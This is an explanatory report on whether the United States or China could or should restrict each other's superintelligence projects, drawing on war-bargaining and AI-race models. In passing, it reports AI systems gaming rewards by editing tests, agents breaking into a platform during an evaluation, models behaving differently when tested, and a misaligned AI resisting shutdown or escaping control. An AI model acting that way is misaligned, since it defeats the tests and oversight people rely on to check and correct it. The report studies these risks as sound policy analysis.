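# Restricting rival superintelligence projects: whether it is necessary and whether it could work, with the United States and China as the example

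## Superintelligence, misalignment and the kinds of restriction

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and programming to persuasion and military planning. Nobody has built it, but several large companies are trying to. Many researchers worry that such a system might pursue goals its makers did not intend and that people would be unable to stop it. A system running in Shanghai could harm people in Chicago, and vice versa, so governments may have a reason to hold back AI projects in other countries. They can refuse to sell chips to those countries, guard their own models against theft, threaten or carry out sabotage, or negotiate limits that bind both sides. Researchers and officials disagree about whether any of this is necessary and whether it would work. They argue mostly about the United States and China,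 which lead AI development.

### Superintelligence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper on AI and national security, defines superintelligence as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower threshold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses AGI to mean a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence would be far more capable than that, perhaps as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

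The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short. AI research is a cognitive task, so a system that is good at it can help build a better system, which can help build a better one still. Researchers call a rapid series of such improvements an intelligence explosion, and Rendall and colleagues think the heavy use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably its early stage. Nobody knows the timing. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 2,778 experts gave even odds that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates for AGI have shortened a good deal since then, and a few people say it has already arrived.

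The political scientist James Fearon has asked how anyone can define superintelligence if, by hypothesis, nobody can currently conceive of it. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. Fearon's objection seems stronger against detailed forecasts of what a superintelligence would do, such as finding every submarine, than against the definition, which sets only a level of performance and does not specify how a system would reach it.

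### Misalignment

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Here, a system pursues a goal if its actions keep steering towards some result, whether or not it has conscious experience.

The problem starts with how developers train these systems. A central method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the training process makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score stands in for what the developer wants. Suppose a company wants working software and rewards a coding model whenever its program passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a good program. It can also earn the same reward with worthless software, by editing the tests or by writing code that recognises them and returns the expected answers.

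In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation run by OpenAI, the company's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation in August 2026. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

Good behaviour in training reveals little about a model's goal, because many different goals produce the same behaviour while the model is being watched. A model whose goal is to help and a model whose goal is to score well act alike until helping and scoring well require different actions. Frontier models can now often detect when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which makes such situations harder to create in a laboratory.

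The usual worry is that a superintelligence would harm people as a by-product rather than out of malice, for instance by using resources they need, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and no off switch. How likely this is remains contested. Some philosophers expect a sufficiently intelligent system to arrive at sound moral views, though it might not act on them. In a 2023 review of the evidence, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Rendall and colleagues also argue that people could stop a misaligned AI only before it became superintelligent. If they are right, any restriction has to act on the project while it is still under way.

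### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Developers make it from compute, algorithms and data. Compute is processing power, which specialised chips supply. Algorithms are the methods of building and training the model. Data is the material it learns from, mostly text, images and code, along with practice tasks.

The model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called model weights, which start as random values. The developer feeds in a stretch of text, the network predicts the next token (often a short word or part of one), and a program compares the prediction with what came next. The program then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After trillions of repetitions, the weights encode a great deal about language and the world. Reinforcement learning then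 trains the model to carry out tasks. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

One arithmetic operation in this process is a FLOP, short for floating-point operation, and the total number of them measures the size of a training run. A common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of weights in use for each token and D the number of training tokens. Making a prediction takes about two operations per weight, and working out the corrections takes about four more. Take 400 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, round figures chosen for illustration. The run then needs 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would take about 2,850 years. Ten thousand such chips would finish in about 104 days, and one thousand would need almost three years. So a state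 that can cut a rival's supply of chips by a factor of ten can, other things being equal, turn a season's work into several years' work.

Other things are rarely equal, because the inputs differ in how easily an outsider can get at them.

Compute is the input most exposed to restriction, because chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and a large share of the advanced ones come from Taiwan. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the strategic role of chips to that of uranium in the nuclear age. A chip shortage also limits how many copies of a model a country can run after training.

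Algorithms are much harder to withhold. A method can leave a company in a published paper or with an engineer who changes jobs, and a better method gets more out of the same chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run such improvements will let people build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. Any restriction that works only through chips would then stop being effective.

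Much training data is on the open internet, so it is hard to deny to a rival. A developer can also train a weaker model on a stronger model's outputs to give it some of the stronger model's abilities. This is called distillation, and a company can try to prevent it by controlling who uses its model and how. The model's weights need even closer guarding, because they are a computer file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of the whole training run without paying for it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and they cannot recall the weights afterwards.

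In December 2026 the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest publicly available models. Chinese developers lead in open-weight models but are behind the American companies overall. The leading American companies also have stronger models that they have not released.

### "Super Intelligence" as Washington uses it

In official American statements, "super intelligence" now means AI in general. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc 2026) reported that the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI. That is roughly any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, including a spam filter. Trump gave his science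 adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. On 6 December, after that deadline, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella 2026) still gave the old statutory definition.

The president's slogan shows that "Super Intelligence" is being used as a new name for AI. In September, before the order, he proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In later remarks, quoted by Hendrix (2026) in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, he said "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." Both are the same boast about AI in general, though a reader who took the second literally would think that the United States had announced a race to build a machine far beyond human ability. Likewise, the State Department's "flagship effort" on Super Intelligence, Pax Silica, is an initiative to strengthen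 the AI supply chain. The White House says China has agreed to use the term too, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two governments covers AI of every kind.

Usage within the United States is uneven. Giella found agencies using both terms on the same web page, and Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Spelling helps somewhat to distinguish the two meanings, since the technology industry typically writes the stronger concept as "superintelligence" and Trump writes his term as "Super Intelligence".

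*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill Sanders and Casar introduced in Congress in September 2026, uses another definition of superintelligence. It would ban any system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. That threshold is much closer to AGI than to superintelligence in the usual sense. The bill would also ban any system capable of planning and executing the disempowerment of humanity, whatever its general level of ability. A government enforcing the ban would have to intervene well before anyone built a system "vastly better" than people.

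### Five means of restriction

In this report, a project is a company's or state's organised effort to build more capable AI, including its staff, chips and models. A restriction is any human-made measure meant to stop or slow a project, from an export rule to an airstrike. Natural obstacles, such as the difficulty of the research, are not restrictions, though they may slow a rival just as much.

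| Means | Who acts | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold chips | States whose firms design or make advanced chips, through export controls (laws that require a licence to send goods, software or technology abroad) | Compute, both for training models and for running them |
| Guard models | AI companies, with help from their governments | Theft of weights and methods, and copying through a model's outputs |
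| Threaten sabotage | A rival state's leaders, intelligence services and armed forces | The decision to make a bid for dominance |
| Attack | A rival state's cyber units, saboteurs or armed forces | The training run, the data centre or the people and power it depends on |
| Agree on mutual limits | Two or more governments, with some means of checking on each other | Each party's own work beyond the agreed line |

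Only a mutual limit needs the consent of the state it restrains. A state can try the other kinds of restriction alone, and may do so in secret, but it must then expect its rival to look for ways around them.

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend tracking chips and securing weights mainly to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and small pariah states. To restrain great powers, they rely on the threat of sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The United States, by contrast, has also used export controls on advanced chips against China, though it has loosened them repeatedly. Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), makes it policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". A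 restriction that keeps a small group from getting a few hundred chips may do much less against a state with its own chip industry.

Sanders and Casar have the most ambitious aim. They would make it American policy to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. Their ban would also apply to American developers, and individuals who broke it could face up to 20 years in prison.

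### Necessity and effectiveness

The case for restricting other countries' projects rests on two claims, and either can be true without the other.

One claim is that restrictions are necessary because, unless people stop or slow projects elsewhere, someone will probably build a misaligned superintelligence. This could be false for several unrelated reasons. Alignment might prove manageable, and the developers who solve it might share the method. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research could succeed even where other kinds of cooperation fail. It is also possible that the rival is not trying to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is racing to do so, and they warn that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

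The other claim is that the restrictions would work. Whether they would depends on what counts as working. A chip embargo that delays a project by two years has succeeded if the aim was to gain time and somebody uses that time to make AI safer, but not if the aim was to prevent superintelligence for good. A measure can also succeed against the project it targets and still fail overall, because a different project, perhaps one nobody was watching, builds superintelligence instead.

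The consequences of error also differ. If restrictions are necessary but do not work, a government that relied on them has lost time it could have spent on alternatives. If they work but were unnecessary, it has lost trade and goodwill, and may have caused a race. A government that restricts only other countries also leaves its own project running, and if a misaligned superintelligence is dangerous wherever it appears, that project could produce the same danger.

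## Why a state would try to stop a rival's project

Governments compete over most technologies without trying to stop foreign research. A country that wants a stronger car industry subsidises its own carmakers, and if another country builds better cars, the first country loses some sales. Blocking a rival's project becomes attractive when coming second seems intolerable, as some people expect it to be with AI.

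### From competing to blocking

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the reasoning in order to argue against it. The reasoning rests on four assumptions: that someone could build AGI soon, that controlling it while competitors do not gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that some other country is already trying to get it or soon will. A government that accepts all four has a reason to avoid anything that slows its own developers, and a similar reason to slow other countries' developers. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, named both aims in August 2026 when he wrote of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

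A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use, requires a lead sufficient for complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) adds that the holder must be able to keep its position indefinitely. The advantage might come from a new weapon, such as one described in Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* that could override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. It might also come from growth, if huge numbers of AI workers sped up research and industry enough to produce military superiority.

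Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think a decisive advantage would require a very fast leap in military power, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. The leap would also have to undermine nuclear deterrents, because a country that can still destroy its attacker's cities is not at the attacker's mercy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that without a decisive advantage, an AI race would have no finish line, just as GDP growth has none, and the losers could catch up later.

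### Success and loss of control

A state might fear that a rival's superintelligence will work as intended and let the rival dominate the state. It might also fear that the rival will lose control of the system. Both fears are reasons to stop the project, but they call for different policies.

A state that fears domination will be most alarmed by a competent rival, and the two have little to agree on because the rival's gain is the state's loss. If the state instead fears that the rival will lose control of its system, a careless rival is the most alarming, and the rival's own people are in as much danger as anyone else. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so every state has a reason to share solutions to the alignment problem. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive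 action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A government that feared only domination might hesitate to share control methods today, since they would also help the rival build a system that works.

Fear of domination by a rival can make a state more likely to lose control of its own AI. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and worry that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

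### The commitment problem

A state might be unable to trust a rival's promise not to abuse its advantage. The same problem can lead to war. War destroys things that both sides could have kept, so both would be better off with a bargain that gave each what it expected to win by fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave two main reasons why rational leaders might still fight. First, each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and can gain by bluffing. Second, there may be a commitment problem, in which both sides prefer a bargain to war but can't trust each other to keep it.

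Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 100 points. The declining state has a 50% chance of winning a war today. Once its rival has built a powerful AI system, that chance will fall to 10%. The winner takes everything, and war costs each side 30 points. For the declining state,

fighting now is worth 0.5 × 100 − 30 = 20 points

fighting later is worth 0.1 × 100 − 30 = −20 points

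If the declining state waits, it will later give up all 100 points to the rising state rather than fight. So waiting is worth nothing to the declining state, while fighting now is worth 20 points.

A permanent split of 50 points each would be much better for both, since war now is worth only 20 to the rising state as well. The rising state may offer that split sincerely, but after the odds have shifted, it could take more without a fight, and nobody could make it keep its word. The declining state foresees this and attacks. The rising state could try to prevent the attack by making a large concession straight away, but that works only if what it can hand over before the shift is worth at least 20 points. A shift that took decades might leave enough time for such a concession, but an intelligence explosion that took a year would leave very little.

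Fearon's model, which runs over many periods, gives a general condition for a preventive attack:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, c is the declining state's cost of war, measured in units of what is at stake in one period, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much each period counts compared with the one before. The bigger the shift in power relative to the cost of war, the stronger the case for attacking. (The formula assumes that fighting later would still be worth something to the declining state. In the example it would not, so the direct comparison applies instead.)

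Fearon wrote that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. It can have this fear without expecting an attack, and without either side being greedy or mistaken about the other. His example is 1914, when German leaders watched Russian military power grow and worried about what Russia would later demand in the Balkans. A Russian promise to hold back would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon thinks this problem made German leaders more willing to risk war, but did not cause the war by itself, since they seem to have hoped that Russia would back down. Powell (2006) found the same basic mechanism in surprise attacks and in disputes over strategic territory.

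Monteiro and Debs (2018) note in *An Economic Theory of War* that the rising state in these models wants peace, because it grows stronger by waiting. A country with a growing lead in AI would therefore have good reason to call for calm whatever it planned to do later, so its rivals would learn little about its plans from such a call.

Superintelligence makes the problem worse in one respect. States normally keep many of their promises because other states would punish them for cheating. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, points out that a state with a decisive strategic advantage is by definition beyond such punishment. The essay estimates a more than 50% chance that a country would gain this advantage by developing superintelligence alone, but it gives no calculation for the figure.

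War is the most damaging way for a state to stop a shift in power. An export rule or a cyberattack does the state much less harm, so it might use one against a shift that was too small or too uncertain to fight over. The damage from war also explains why a war between the United States and China may be unlikely even if the logic is sound. In the example, if war did 60 points of damage to the declining state, fighting now would be worth −10 and it would wait. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something ostensibly harmless. They also note that states have fought preventive wars before, and that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think a state would be most likely to take such a risk if its rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

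### Racing and caution

Competition can also make an accident more likely, whoever wins. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a simple model in which n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

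A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the team's enmity toward its rivals. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill a team can have, μ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

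s = μ / (en)

or at s = 1 if that figure is higher than 1. At this point no team can do better by changing its safety level alone, a situation that game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ set at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

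| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other and, in most settings, when there are fewer of them. More surprisingly, it is more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry. The essay on AI and war tentatively favours more openness about AI capabilities, because states are less likely to fight by mistake when they know each other's strength. Both points could be right, in which case successful spying might prevent a war but also speed up the race.

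The model also gives a reason to hold a rival back. When every team's capability is known, the leading team picks a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the next team, up to a maximum of 1. The leading team is therefore more cautious when its lead is bigger, until it reaches that maximum. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead of China so that it could give up part of its lead to improve safety.

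But restrictions can also increase enmity. Suppose the leader is 0.4 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so it chooses a safety level of 0.8. It then imposes an embargo, which increases its lead to 0.6 but also raises enmity to 1. Its safety level falls to 0.6, which makes a disaster twice as likely even though the embargo has slowed the rival. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between Washington and Beijing, but the example shows that a bigger lead is not enough to make the leader safer.

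In the model, a leader takes the right precautions for its situation because it understands the danger, but a real government might not. Rendall and colleagues say the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. *The Manhattan Trap* uses the assumptions behind such proposals to argue against racing. Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care above all about survival. They argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to win the race.

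The first risk is war. If China knows that an American superintelligence would put it at America's mercy, it has a strong motive to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or a limited strike on data centres. Katzke and Futerman see only three situations in which China would lack this motive. If China did not understand what was at stake, it would not be racing, and the United States would have nobody to beat. If the United States tried to keep the project secret, China would probably still notice because the project would need so much power, equipment and staff. If China thought it could win, the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Espionage does not solve the problem, because China could erase the American lead by stealing the model, and would find force more attractive if it could not.

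Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten whoever built it if it escaped. To give a decisive advantage, it would have to improve very suddenly, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. The last danger is a coup, which would become much easier because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners.

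Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to race only if the other does, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Those who favour racing usually treat it as a prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs below are illustrative, and only their order matters to the argument.

| | Prisoner's dilemma, from Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Trust dilemma, from Katzke and Futerman |
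|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

Suppose a state in the trust dilemma thinks the chance that the other will hold back is q. Holding back is then worth 10q to it and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so holding back is better whenever q is above one in nine. In his 1995 article, Fearon thought it far-fetched that a handful of states would fail to solve a problem of this kind if coordination were the only obstacle.

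The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether winning alone is worse than mutual restraint. An official who is confident that American engineers can control a superintelligence, and that China will not attack, will prefer winning alone, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* gives reasons to be less confident, but it takes no position on how likely loss of control is. Formal models also give different results. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players race if the winner's advantage is big enough, however large the shared catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could instead drive countries towards a moratorium.

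Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build it, and it regards any result of that as being as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. If some restriction cut the chance of China building it to 5%, holding back would be safer. Restricting a rival can therefore make restraint the safer choice for a state, but this helps only if the state then holds back.

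### Whether there is a race

A state has less reason to stop a rival that is not trying to build superintelligence, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to build it. They name three risks of a race: the United States could lose, the race could start a war, and humanity could lose control of AI altogether.

The AI competition between the United States and China largely lacks the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has let Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh finds that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

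China's public behaviour is weak evidence of whether it is racing to build superintelligence, since a government that was racing might well hide it. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a project of this size would be hard to conceal, the lack of visible signs is some evidence that China isn't racing now. It is little guide to next year, since China could change course quickly.

AI companies also benefit from the story. Rendall and colleagues say that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with past cases in which self-interested groups with inside knowledge exaggerated foreign threats. For instance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note OpenAI's argument that some rules on using copyrighted material would hurt America's chances against China. A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, but governments get much of their information about AI from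 these companies, so they have good reason to check it elsewhere before acting on it.

### Disbelief and nuclear deterrents

Rendall and colleagues expect many political leaders to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive war less likely, but it would also lead them to neglect the danger of losing control. Such leaders may still restrict foreign AI for ordinary military and commercial reasons. In 2024 Katzke and Futerman judged that the dominant view in Washington was that the United States should keep a general technological lead over China, not race to superintelligence in particular.

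In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), published by RAND, Fearon himself argues that AI, including superintelligence, probably won't free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. If nuclear weapons would also deter a China or America that had superintelligence, getting there first would not bring domination.

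To escape the threat of nuclear retaliation, a state would need either a first strike that destroyed all of its enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right without a rehearsal, and the enemy could add decoys. A cyberattack on the enemy's command systems would probably disable them only for a while, and the enemy could isolate them further from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb smuggled into a port. A superintelligence would still be limited by its hardware and information, so it could not predict, for example, a choice that a general made by tossing a coin in private.

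Fearon makes one large exception, for AI that could control minds. Someone who could manipulate a country's leaders or officers would not need to find its submarines. Rendall and colleagues are more doubtful that anyone can set limits in advance on what AI could do, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but Fearon replies to such arguments that if people may imagine any capability, the only rational policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere at once, and few of those who favour racing want that.

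His argument seems strong enough to lower the odds of a decisive strategic advantage considerably, but it does not remove the motive for blocking a rival's project. He accepts that AI could improve conventional targeting and help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. States might also act on a mistaken fear of being disarmed, especially in a crisis. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. A secure submarine fleet may not deter a system that has escaped human control, even if it deters the system's makers.

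### Whether restraint could weaken the motive

If the problem is that a rising state cannot commit to restraint, the state might look for ways to make that commitment possible. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival, even if it became able to.

Most of the usual ways to reassure a rival work badly. A public promise puts a government's reputation at stake, but a state that dominated the world could do without its reputation. A gesture that requires sacrifice proves little, because an aggressive government would make the same sacrifice to gain time to reach a dominant position. Voters also replace leaders, and power changes what leaders want, so a president's sincere promise reveals little about what the government will do later. The United States could place assets with a third party and forfeit them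 if it broke its word, which would be a real loss, but perhaps a small one compared with the gains from domination.

A stronger method would be to build AI systems that refused to help dominate other countries. Rivals would then have to be convinced that the systems would refuse, and that no secret data centre held others that would help. A system that refused might also help to build a successor that would not refuse, or do harmless research that led to an invention soldiers could use without the system's help.

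Still, a rival may not need complete reassurance. It might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it. In the earlier example, fighting now is worth 20 points to the declining state. If waiting would leave it with 50 of the 100 points when its rival turned out to be restrained, and nothing otherwise, it should wait as long as it puts the chance of being dominated below 60%. If it is 90% sure of each of the three steps, given the ones before, that chance is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and it attacks. If American measures lower its confidence in the last step, that the United States would use its advantage, from 90% to 70%, the chance falls to about 57%, and it waits. A modest change in belief can be enough to prevent an attack when a state is close to that threshold, though no government can know how close its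 rival is.

A rising state can also give up some of its strength, which requires less trust than a promise about how it will use that strength. Fearon noted that in classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. For the weaker side, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes greater resilience, which should make coming second less frightening.

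Restraint of this kind does not address a rival's fear that the United States will lose control of its system, because an AI that has escaped is not bound by its maker's promises. It might even increase the risk of losing control, because engineers might have to make an AI's goals very hard to change to guarantee that it and all its successors kept refusing to help with domination. Patell and Guest point out that many researchers regard the ability to change an AI's goals as essential for preventing accidents.

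## Whether preventing a misaligned superintelligence requires stopping other projects

A government may fear a rival's project without needing to stop it. The danger might pass for some other reason, or the government might have a better way to protect itself. The argument that people must stop other projects rests on four premises:

1. A misaligned superintelligence would endanger everyone, wherever someone built it.
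2. Several projects could build one.
3. Competition pushes these projects to cut precautions, so at least one of them is likely to get alignment wrong.
4. A project that got alignment right could not protect the world from one that got it wrong.

If all four are true, good engineering in one country is not enough to prevent a misaligned superintelligence. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has proposed an international halt to superintelligence research. It similarly argues that a single incautious project outside the halt could cancel out the sacrifices of every country that had joined. The fourth premise is the most doubtful, and most of the alternatives to restriction are attempts to show that it is false.

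### One system anywhere

A superintelligence could copy itself to any country with computers able to run it, so national borders would offer little protection. This would matter less if its goals did not require anything people need. In *AI Survival Stories* (2025), Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that people could survive alongside an AI that was indifferent to them if it had no reason to destroy them. For example, it might pursue only obscure mathematics or leave to explore space.

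They doubt that the danger would end there, because even such a system would compete with people for resources and might resist their control. If it did simply leave, its developers would have nothing to sell and would start building another.

A misaligned AI might also act too soon and fail. The essay *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to expect this. A system that expects its developer to shut it down may prefer a small chance of success to none. Another may overestimate its abilities, or want something well short of taking over the world. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom the essay quotes, notes that a model facing replacement within months may have to act as soon as it has any chance. People could survive such attempts and learn from them. But the systems that failed would be roughly as capable as people or less so, and surviving them would be little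 evidence about whether anyone would survive a superintelligence.

A restriction that applied only to superintelligence might come too late. Cappelen and colleagues think that millions of human-level AIs in charge of much of the economy and many weapons could be dangerous, even if none of them were superintelligent.

### Several projects in a hurry

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that people can't simply decide not to build AGI, because the chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He expected that two years after the leading project gained the ability to destroy the world, five others would have it too. The figures are a guess, but they illustrate why a halt by the leader alone would probably fail. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that the runner-up would catch up and carry on.

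The premise would be false if superintelligence were too hard for anyone to build. Some critics argue that larger language models will never learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train on. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such obstacles might last for decades but are much less likely to last for the millennia they consider. A government deciding what to do this year has reason to care about the coming decades, so it should give the critics' argument more weight than Cappelen and colleagues do. Still, it would be unwise to rely on that argument after the progress of the last two years.

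The number of projects that could build a superintelligence affects both how necessary restrictions are and how easily they could be enforced. If only two companies could build one, restricting the second would be fairly easy, but if fifty could, restrictions would be much more necessary and much harder to enforce. Several of the leading projects are American, so export controls on China don't restrict them.

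The race model described earlier gives one reason to expect competitors to cut precautions. The MIRI team adds that a company would collect the profits from getting close to superintelligence but would not pay for the damage if everyone died. If only the careful projects slow down, the careless ones become more likely to finish first.

There is a reasonable argument that slowing AI development improves safety less than it seems to, because it might slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present this argument but reject it as a reason to race. Alignment researchers need advanced models to study, since results from weak models may not carry over to strong ones, and advanced models can also do some of the research themselves. I think this counts more against stopping very early than against stopping at all, because a developer that pauses after building an advanced model can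 still study it and use it for alignment research.

Developers may also be careless for reasons other than competition. Cappelen and colleagues expect researchers who have a perfectly safe system to keep making it more powerful, because giving up a little control may bring a large gain in ability. A company with no rivals would face the same temptation. Removing the competition would probably make a project somewhat more careful, but that isn't a reason to expect the project to be safe.

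### How the risks add up

Suppose two projects each have a 20% chance of producing a catastrophic misaligned superintelligence, and that the risks are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in the other no more likely. The numbers are invented. If p and q are the two risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 36%

Blocking one project leaves a 20% risk of a misaligned superintelligence, all of it from the project that remains. Blocking a rival does not make one's own system safer. The outcome then depends on how the remaining project behaves and whether the blocked one really stopped.

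| What happens | First project's risk | Second project's risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| The second stops, the first carries on as before | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| The second stops, the first takes more care | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| The second stops, the first hurries or hides its work | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| The second goes underground and takes less care | 20% | 30% | 44% |

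The first project might take more care because it no longer has a competitor close behind. It might instead rush because it expects the blockade to fail. Or it might hide its work because it fears retaliation, and so lose the outside experts who would have caught its mistakes. In this example, blocking the rival makes the world safer only if the first project's own risk stays below 36%.

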